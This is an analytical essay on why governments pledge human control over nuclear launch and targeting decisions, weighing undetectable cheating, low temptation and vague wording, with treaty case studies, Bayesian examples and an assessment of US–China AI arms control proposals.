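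Coe and Vaynman find that an unmonitored agreement becomes more likely as detection improves, when the temptation to cheat is held constant. This contradicts the idea that poor detection makes agreements easier. Poor detection is harmless only where there is little to gain by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman also leave out a case that may matter more for human-control pledges. In their appendix, they assume that the first state would arm if there were no agreement, because otherwise the rival would have nothing to prevent. This excludes a government that thinks an automated launch system is too dangerous to build. Such a government can sincerely promise restraint without receiving anything in return. The model therefore explains bargains much better than it explains public statements.

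### If successful cheating stays hidden

Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has finished arming, because the state wants to show its new power in order to demand better terms. The assumption makes sense for a state that has just built its first nuclear bomb. It also fits a government that automates its launch system to frighten a rival, as in the crisis Schwartz and Horowitz described to British politicians.

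It fits most other hidden automation poorly, including Perimeter, which stayed secret for years. An army that lets software choose its targets strikes faster whether or not the enemy knows why, so it has no reason to announce the change.

The assumption makes a large difference in the example. When *τ* is zero, the whole expected loss of 0.57 comes from the chance that the attempt succeeds and becomes known. If nobody ever learned of the success, the cheat would go on collecting its reward for restraint and would enjoy the hidden advantage as well. Let *G* be the value of that advantage. Changing the cheat's payoff in this way gives a different condition:

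*δτ*(1 − *λ*)*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*

With *τ* at zero, the left-hand side is zero. If *G* is 4, the temptation is again 0.28, so the agreement fails, although the original condition held at the same temptation. For the agreement to hold, the rival would need to detect at least about 5.5% of attempts. Without any detection, it holds only if *G* is at most about 1.05, where the expected advantage equals the cost of the attempt. Above that, the state is tempted to cheat and the agreement cannot restrain it.

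*G* may well be smaller than *W* − *V*, since a secret weapon can't win concessions from a rival that doesn't know about it. For Perimeter, *G* would be the value of surer retaliation and of less pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on a doubtful warning. For target-selection software, it would be the military value of the time saved, minus the harm from extra mistakes.

Another difference is that the rival in the model never accuses an honest state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because an honest state may be punished anyway. Clues to hidden automation, such as a fast reaction in an exercise, are ambiguous enough to make false alarms a serious problem.

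### What inspectors learn besides compliance

If the rival's own spies and satellites can't detect cheating well enough, the two sides could add inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would then always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying. This is because, however strong the temptation to cheat, the two sides could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

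Real inspectors learn more than whether a country is cheating, which creates the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or to build better-aimed weapons. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

For example, suppose two nuclear powers need at least a 0.055 probability of detecting cheating in each round for a ban on automated launches to work. Visits to radar stations would give them 0.03, and adding visits to command bunkers would raise that to 0.06. If the bunker visits would also show each side how to destroy the other's leadership in a surprise attack, both will refuse them, and there will be no agreement.

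Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, whose construction spies could watch, but not aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. British ministers feared that if France saw "the bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

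Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors in the 1990s had a similar cause. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the security office that guarded him. That office had also hidden the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. A state could likewise have security reasons for refusing to open its nuclear command system to a rival, so its refusal is weak evidence that it has automated anything.

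Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem. In the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed inspectors at a single missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This worked because the banned object had to pass through the gate. But a decision leaves a command post as speech or data, and neither shows whether a person made it. Mittelsteadt's drone inspections would have the same difficulty with commands that arrive by radio.

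Third parties can also help, if both sides trust them to report violations and keep everything else secret. A government might not trust them, because the United States used inspectors as spies in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with one another more easily, because journalists and published budgets already reveal much of what inspectors would look for.

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used. A missile silo is easy to recognize, and a visit to one reveals little about the rest of the economy. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Inspectors therefore have to examine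 the fermenter more closely, and they see more of what its owner wants to hide.

Governments have reached few agreements on technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They have no treaty limiting cyber weapons, for instance. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Target-selection software has both problems because it resembles ordinary data analysis and runs on the same networks as the intelligence it uses.

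The Biological Weapons Convention is the main exception. It bans weapons based on a technology of this kind but has no inspections. This gives some support to the view that pledges are easier to make when cheating cannot be detected. But if that were true, we would also expect governments to have signed a treaty without inspections on cyber weapons or anti-satellite weapons, and they have not.

Pledges might avoid this problem by limiting what armies do instead of what they own. In 1925, governments agreed not to use poison gas in war but did not ban its production. Victims and journalists could often observe its use. Human-control pledges also limit conduct, but they mostly lack this advantage because a strike looks the same from outside whether a human or a machine chose the target.

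Better sensors may help less than expected. Daley argues that AI tools that make violations easier to detect also let a rival infer more from the records each side hands over. For example, sealed strike records might prove that officers approved every attack, but also show how fast a headquarters could work and when it was short of staff. A government that expects such analysis to improve has a reason to hand over less now.

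### Promises to do what one was already doing

Besides poor detection, modest requirements can make a pledge easy. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that most countries obey most treaties, even when nobody enforces them, because most treaties require only small changes from what the countries would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

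An agreement's "depth of cooperation" is the size of the change it requires. By this measure, several famous arms agreements were shallow. A 1972 American–Soviet agreement froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. A second agreement, signed in 1979, let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need heavier penalties. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

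Some pledges may be easy to make simply because they require giving up little. When Clinton promised in 1998 not to aim missiles at China, the United States had not aimed its missiles at any country for four years. He would have had just as little to lose if Chinese inspectors had been able to read the missiles' computers, apart from any secrets they might have learned by doing so.

Egel and Vaynman reject the belief that states sign only what they plan to do anyway, and the Soviet biological weapons program is a clear counterexample. An agreement can also require more of some members than of others. The biological weapons treaty, for example, required much more of the Soviet Union than of the United States.

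Downs and colleagues also describe a case in which detection clearly mattered. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could watch. Tankers discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, negotiators instead required separate tanks for the seawater that steadies an empty ship, to keep it from mixing with oil. Port officials could check a tanker's equipment and certificate, and detaining a ship cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive.

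Governments thus accepted a rule they could barely check, then negotiated one they could check 24 years later. This partly supports the idea that pledges are easier to make when cheating cannot be detected. But they later accepted the more expensive rule because it could work. Gubrud and Altmann's glass box for drones takes a similar approach, since inspectors can more easily check whether a drone carries the device than how its operator behaved.

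In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. They range from treaties with intrusive inspections to agreements that rely on each side to report on itself.

Vaynman argues that political upheaval in one country can lead to either lightly or strictly monitored agreements. States that expect each other to hold back may need no written agreement. If a change of leadership makes one of them less sure of the other, they may write down their understanding and add light monitoring. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing, but upheaval may give them enough hope to try an agreement, though only with strict monitoring. On this account, light monitoring usually indicates that neither side expects the other to be strongly tempted to cheat, rather than that both hope to cheat.

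Vaynman's total of 225 can't show whether poor detection makes promises more common. It includes only written agreements with explicit rules, which leaves out the promises that are easiest to make, such as Cooper's video. A proper test would also need to include promises that governments considered but refused to make.

### No detection, no temptation or vague wording

A pledge may therefore be easy to make because outsiders couldn't detect a breach, because the maker doesn't want to do what it forbids, or because its wording is so loose that almost nothing would break it. The table compares these explanations across several pledges and proposals. Its entries on temptation are judgments, since governments rarely reveal what they would like to do in secret.

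| Pledge or proposal | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Temptation | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile targeting, 1994 | No | Very low | Precise | Agreed |
| Biological weapons, United States | With difficulty | Low | Fairly precise | Signed and kept |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | With difficulty | High | Fairly precise | Signed and broken |
| Ban on underground nuclear tests, 1963 | Not reliably | High | Precise | Left out of the treaty |
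| Binding limits on autonomous weapons | With difficulty | High for some states | Disputed | Not agreed after ten years of talks |
| UN resolution 80/23 on nuclear command | No | Probably low for most | Partly vague | No nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| Russia's "decisive role" for people, 2026 | No | Unclear | Very vague | Announced |
| Cooper's promise on strikes, 2026 | Rarely | High | Easy to satisfy | Announced |
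| Federal Court of Canada, 2023 | Sometimes | Moderate | Fairly precise | Announced |

The failed proposals are the best evidence that poor detection is not enough to make a pledge easy to make. A secret underground test and an autonomous drone attack are both hard to prove, and governments did not agree to ban either. The difference between these proposals and the missile-targeting promise is how much a cheat could gain. The talks on autonomous weapons are a less clear case because they require consensus. Many of the states that supported a binding rule also probably had little prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons, so they gave up little by supporting it.

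The Soviet signature on the biological weapons treaty is the best evidence that pledges are easier to make when cheating cannot be detected. Moscow was strongly tempted to cheat, and the treaty's wording was clear enough to rule out Biopreparat's work, yet Soviet leaders signed. They would have been much less likely to sign if inspectors could have visited any laboratory they chose. But the Soviet Union had opposed foreign inspections for decades, even in areas where it had no plan to cheat, so its dislike of inspectors doesn't show that the chance to cheat attracted it to the treaty, and it may have wanted the credit for signing.

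The American signature on the same treaty needs a different explanation. Nixon had given up the weapons more than two years earlier, so the lack of temptation to cheat is enough to explain it. Comparing the two cases is unusually helpful because both governments were dealing with the same text and neither would face inspectors.

The United States, Britain, France and Russia all voted against Resolution 80/23, which demanded human control, although each has made a pledge in its own words. Outsiders could check the resolution's demand no better than they could check those pledges. If the difficulty of detecting cheating were what made the pledges easy to make, voting for the resolution should have been easy too. Governments seem to prefer wording that they control. However, the resolution also asked them to explain how they keep people in charge, which might have made their conduct slightly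 easier to check, so the vote doesn't completely separate the effect of wording from the effect of detection.

The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies support the same conclusion. It rejected Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, although Anthropic apparently had no good way to check compliance, and accepted OpenAI's, which OpenAI said it could verify. If the Pentagon had mainly wanted promises it could break unnoticed, it would probably have preferred Anthropic's limit. But OpenAI's limit was looser, because it deferred to existing law and Pentagon policy. This wording probably mattered more than the risk of detection, though the negotiations were private and the companies may have differed in other ways that influenced the Pentagon.

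Pledges can be easy to make even when cheating can be detected. A court that breaks its pledge is much more likely to be caught than a nuclear command that does, yet courts have freely promised that judges will make the decisions. This may be partly because the known penalties are mild, mostly withdrawn orders and some embarrassment. Courts also give up little by promising what most judges think they should do anyway.

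Cooper's promise is harder to explain. His officers had a strong reason to save time, so a lack of temptation can't explain it. The promise could have been easy to make because outsiders could rarely detect a breach, or because its wording is easy to satisfy. A stricter promise might show which mattered more. Suppose Congress asked the Pentagon to pledge that an officer would spend at least five minutes on each target, but gave no outsiders access to the logs. If commanders refused, loose wording would be the better explanation for the original promise, and if they agreed readily, poor detection would look more important.

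States made the nuclear pledges more because they had little temptation to automate and the wording was vague than because cheating was hard to detect. This is uncertain, because the evidence for low temptation is partly circular. It is easy to infer from a state's promise not to use automation that it doesn't want to. Perimeter gives reason to doubt that Russia in particular has little temptation, since Soviet leaders spent a decade building this system for nearly automatic retaliation.

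These cases are too few to prove a general rule. Three explanations, each present or absent, make eight combinations, and the table has only nine rows, several of which involve the same governments. The nuclear powers also copy one another's language, so their statements aren't independent. The selection is biased too, because it includes only promises that became public and violations that someone discovered. Governments that quietly refused to make an undetectable pledge would be the most useful evidence against the claim, but ministries seldom publish such refusals.

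## How much an uncheckable pledge is worth

A pledge that required little sacrifice from a government may still be worth something. It may give rivals a reason to change their beliefs about that government, and it may change how the government behaves. Either effect can occur without the other. A pledge could show that a government was already cautious without making it more so, or it could change an army's training while every rival dismissed it as propaganda.

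### What a pledge should do to a rival's beliefs

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose American analysts are 80% sure that a rival keeps humans in control of its nuclear launches, and the rival then publicly pledges to do so. The analysts think that 95% of states with human control would make such a pledge, but so would 90% of states without it. Their new belief should be

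(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 81%

The pledge raises their belief by only one percentage point because they think a state without human control is almost as likely to make it. If only 30% of states without human control would make the pledge, 0.30 replaces 0.90 in the formula and the belief rises to about 93%.

With the same numbers, a refusal to pledge would be much stronger evidence than a pledge:

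| Share of states without human control that would pledge | Belief after a pledge | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 30% | 93% | 22% |

Real refusals are weaker evidence against human control than this, because states with human control refuse more than 5% of the time. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a text promising human control over all actions concerning nuclear use, and China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower statement with Biden. The United States and China declined to join the declaration at the next summit, in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Governments evidently refuse for diplomatic reasons as well as military ones. If 60% of states with human control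 would sign a text and 50% of the others would, a signature should raise the analysts' belief that a state has human control from 80% to 83%, and a refusal should lower it to 76%.

The analysts can also learn from what happens after the pledge. Suppose they think there is an 81% chance that the pledge is being kept, and outsiders would have a 1% chance of discovering a breach that lasted all year. A cheat would then go unnoticed for the year 99% of the time, so a year without a reported breach would leave the analysts' estimate at about 81%. Even 30 such years would raise it only to about 85%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, a single year without a reported breach would raise it to about 98%.

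All these figures start from a belief of 80%, which some people would call far too low. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to automate nuclear decisions would lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over such power. For someone already 99% sure, even the more informative pledge above would add less than a percentage point. The conflicting accounts of Perimeter don't show whether such confidence is justified.

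### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes no money or effort and the sender faces no penalty for lying. Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides share some interests. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, each can believe the other's hand signal because neither gains from a collision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages become vaguer as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until the messages convey nothing. A costly signal, by contrast, is an action that is easier for a sincere party to take than for an insincere one.

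In the nuclear case, rival states' interests overlap only partly. A state that keeps people in control wants its rival to know, so that the rival feels less pressure to automate. A state that has secretly automated to guarantee retaliation also wants its rival to believe that people are in control, so it would make the same pledge. But a state that had automated to frighten others would want them to know, and a pledge of human control would undermine the threat.

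The 30% in the example could arise if a third of the states without human control had automated secretly and 90% of those would pledge, while the other two-thirds had automated to make threats and would never pledge. The pledge would then be good evidence that the rival was not planning to threaten anyone with an automated launch, but almost no evidence against a hidden system like Perimeter.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can send a costly signal. It can sink costs, which it bears from the start whatever it does later, or it can tie its hands, so that it faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. Tying hands fails when outsiders can't detect a breach, because nobody will impose the penalty. A government that wants rivals to believe an uncheckable pledge therefore has to sink costs.

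Treaties can impose such a burden. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that a government has to build political support before it ratifies one. The Biden–Xi statement required no vote in either country. An up-front burden is also more convincing if it falls more heavily on a cheat than on an honest government. For example, a government could close an office that was developing automated launch software. It would lose little unless it still wanted the software, in which case it would have to rebuild the program in secret.

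### Do treaties constrain governments or only screen them?

States choose which promises to make, so it is hard to measure whether a promise changes what a state does. The best-known argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict everyday international payments, such as an importer's purchase of foreign currency to pay for goods. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) used yearly records on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of their yearly records, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

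That gap of 50 percentage points may reflect the kind of country that signs. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 points less likely. Von Stein objected that countries also differ in ways nobody can measure, such as how committed their leaders are to open markets. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so doctors can't tell the effect of the drug from the effect of being ill.

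Von Stein's data showed that much of the change came before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before signing. After adjusting for unmeasured differences, von Stein estimated the commitment's effect at about 13 points and concluded that it had little power of its own to constrain governments.

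Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that expects to comply is more likely to sign, but if it later faces a crisis it did not foresee, it will try harder to keep its word because its reputation is at stake. They also counted policy changes before signing as a possible effect of the treaty, since a government may make them in order to sign.

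They also had statistical objections. They found that much of the drop from 27 points to 13 came from a different way of handling time, and that correcting for selection alone reduced the estimate only from 13.7 to 9.8 points for countries that had restricted payments within the past year. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got an effect close to Simmons's original one. The estimated effect depends a great deal on the method. Simmons later called the available methods for separating a treaty's effect from the reasons for signing it "highly imperfect".

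Even a treaty that only screens is useful to a rival's analysts, because states unwilling to comply seldom sign it. But Article VIII screened well because the IMF could see a country's restrictions before it signed, whereas no outsider can look inside China's launch system before a summit. If signing does constrain governments, that effect may also be weaker for human-control pledges, because breaches are harder to notice than blocked payments, which banks and traders see at once.

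### What happened when governments signed human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a closer comparison because checks on them are weak and other states rarely retaliate over a breach. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries' ratification of these treaties with ratings of their conduct over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation.

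Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But once Hathaway accounted for other influences, such as wealth and war, she found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better conduct, and several for which it appeared to be associated with worse. Full democracies were an exception, with better practices after ratification. In a later essay, she wrote that torture was, on average, almost indistinguishable between countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture and those that had not.

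Hathaway suggested that when nobody checks what governments do, they get credit for the position they take. Signing a treaty is easy, and it may relieve the pressure on them to make harder changes. She added that her results didn't prove that treaties make conduct worse. Countries with bad records may be more likely to sign, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have signed.

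Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks argued in 2003 that ratification is one step in a long process of changing laws and habits, so comparing countries by the date they ratified can miss its effect. They also doubted that signing spares governments much criticism. In 2014 Christopher Fariss found that monitors had become stricter over the decades, which made later conduct look worse than it was. When he corrected for this, ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment of prisoners and opponents, not worse. This is a serious problem for Hathaway's most surprising result, though it doesn't prove that the treaty caused the better treatment.

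Where treaties do help, the pressure seems to come mostly from inside the country. Swaine (2012), reviewing a later book by Simmons, says she plays down foreign influence and credits local people, who can use the treaty to sue, organize or put a subject on the legislature's agenda. *Justice Lost*, a 2007 paper by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, found little sign that the treaties improved the most repressive states, where such people have the least freedom to act. So a human-control pledge is most likely to matter in a court, where litigants and lawyers can use it, and least likely to matter in a secret launch system in a country without a free press.

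### How a pledge could bind the government that makes it

**Domestic law** can make a pledge binding on officials. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls writing human oversight of nuclear decisions into American law "essential but insufficient". Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act mostly states a policy. A stronger version would forbid spending on a banned system, as a 2023 bill in Congress proposed for nuclear launches by autonomous AI. The accountants and contracting officers who handle the money would then have their own reason to refuse to pay for it.

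The Iran–Contra affair shows that such a ban can hinder a breach without preventing it. In October 1984 Congress barred US agencies involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff kept the rebels supplied anyway, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran, but the ban forced them to find money elsewhere and rely on a small, clumsy network. The operation came out two years later, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. A prosecutor eventually charged 14 people. An army that wanted to skip human review could break a spending ban much more easily, because letting officers approve targets faster costs nothing.

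**Orders and procurement rules** work more slowly, and pledges that shape hardware should last longer than those that shape only instructions. If a pledge leads engineers to design a launch console that needs two people, a later government has to pay for new equipment before it can remove either person. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about the American nuclear command system, which is three generations old and would cost billions to rebuild. The 1994 targeting promise, by contrast, changed only the settings of American missiles, which crews could quickly reverse. A commander can also withdraw an order about targeting reviews as quietly as he gave it.

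**Officers and clerks** can refuse to break a pledge or report others who do. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer who judged the Soviet alarm of 1983 false, told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov was not enforcing any pledge, but a pledge could give an officer like him a rule to cite.

Armed forces don't always welcome officers who question their procedures. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A pledge that is only a policy may not protect the next person who asks, because soldiers' duty to disobey clearly illegal orders doesn't extend to orders that merely break a policy. Automation also removes people who could object. If software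 replaces twenty officers at a command post, those twenty potential witnesses are gone, and only the engineers and their managers know what changed. Protecting engineers who report a breach is therefore especially valuable.

A pledge can also give people a standard for assigning blame after something goes wrong. In survey experiments published in 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had never made the threat. Voters might likewise punish a president more for breaking a pledge of human control than for automating the same decision without having made a pledge. But the pledge would have to be clear enough for voters to tell when it had been broken, and Cooper's pledge hardly was.

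Finally, a pledge may give governments an opening for further talks. In an unofficial dialogue, experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing agreed that humans should control nuclear launches. Biden and Xi later endorsed the same principle, according to a transcript published by Brookings (2025). In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from CISS, the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue. In September they agreed on regular exchanges about very powerful AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

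It is hard to know how much of this the 2024 pledge caused, since AI also became far more capable and alarming in those two years. Earlier unofficial advice had less success. Jiang (2026) notes that experts from both countries had warned that cyberattacks could disrupt nuclear command systems, but official US–China policy did not include their points. The wording has also become looser as its scope has grown. The 2024 statement concerned one kind of decision, while the Chinese account of the September 2026 meeting refers to keeping AI in general "under human control". Bessent's version in November requires only that a human be "involved" in a major operation.

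### The case that these pledges do harm

Critics worry most about false reassurance. In the Bayesian example, analysts who know that most cheats would pledge should put the chance that the rival has automated at 19%. If they wrongly treat the pledge as the more informative kind, they will put it at 7%, and may stop funding the intelligence work that could detect automation. Voters are more likely than analysts to make this mistake, and leaders can encourage it, as Clinton did by repeatedly telling Americans that no Russian missiles were aimed at them.

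The wording of a pledge can also mislead. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that a human "in the loop" of a nuclear system has traditionally meant someone who checked the warning information, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. A government could keep using the phrase after software had taken over every step but the last. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini raise the same concern about programs that advise commanders.

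Supporters can reply that governments should correct their claims rather than withdraw their pledges. This is a good answer for officials who want to be accurate. But politicians gain more from reassuring voters than from explaining uncertainty, so the pledge can be expected to create some false reassurance.

A pledge may also become an excuse for doing nothing more, as Hathaway feared with human rights treaties. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It focuses on how military organizations use AI more broadly. Leaders who have renounced automated launch may feel that they have dealt with the subject, even as their staffs buy software to interpret warnings. The two governments have kept talking and widened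 the topic since 2024, which is some evidence against this, but nobody knows whether they would have gone further without an easy first promise.

The remaining objection is that only honest states bear the burden. If an army reviews every target and its enemy merely claims to, the enemy gains time. For nuclear launches, an honest state gives up little by keeping the pledge if it already considers automation too dangerous. For targeting, the burden depends on the kind of strike. Eleven officers could have given every target on the first day in Iran a five-minute review in one eight-hour shift. That is a small burden for an army attacking fixed sites from a list, but review would be a much heavier one when a missile launcher is about to drive away or when drones face an enemy that reacts in seconds.

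An honest army can also protect itself by making its pledge conditional. It could promise to keep humans in a certain role for as long as its rival appears to, and to announce any change. But when neither side can see what the other is doing, the condition could let a nervous general use a rumor to argue for automating.

### Whether to extend the US–China nuclear pledge

RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the 2024 statement is narrow in scope. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with a former State Department arms control specialist, calls it only a starting point. CNAS (2026) urged Trump in May to reaffirm the pledge and have experts from both governments work on the details of AI in nuclear operations.

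The fullest recent proposal is Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), which has one American and one Chinese author. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

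Sisson's rule would apply to events that the victim might notice, unlike a secret change to a launch system. But the victim would not see who or what had started the intrusion. As AsiaOne notes, a country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order. The rule might still be worth having because both countries could lose a great deal if faulty software started such an attack, so their interests overlap more here than over most weapons.

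Jiang's shared definition would do more to make a pledge informative. He fears that the two countries could use identical words to justify different amounts of automation. If the definition said, for example, that an officer must examine the original sensor data before telling the president about an attack, a state that had automated that step would have to refuse to sign, lie outright or change its system. Some would refuse, so a signature would be better evidence of human control than it is now. The main difficulty is that states with human control might also refuse, to avoid revealing how their warning systems work.

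Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging the September agreements as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and don't limit either country's AI. By that standard, they would succeed if they made misunderstandings less likely, even if neither side learned what software the other had installed. Perry World House is also optimistic about this route, arguing that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years, and that nuclear risks may be easier to discuss in talks about AI than in traditional arms control talks.

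The hotline has drawn the most specific criticism. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Even a prompt answer could be false, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack would have reason to call it an accident. But the hotline is the only promise in the proposal that each side can check the other is keeping. If both governments promised to answer within an hour, either could test the other with an unannounced call.
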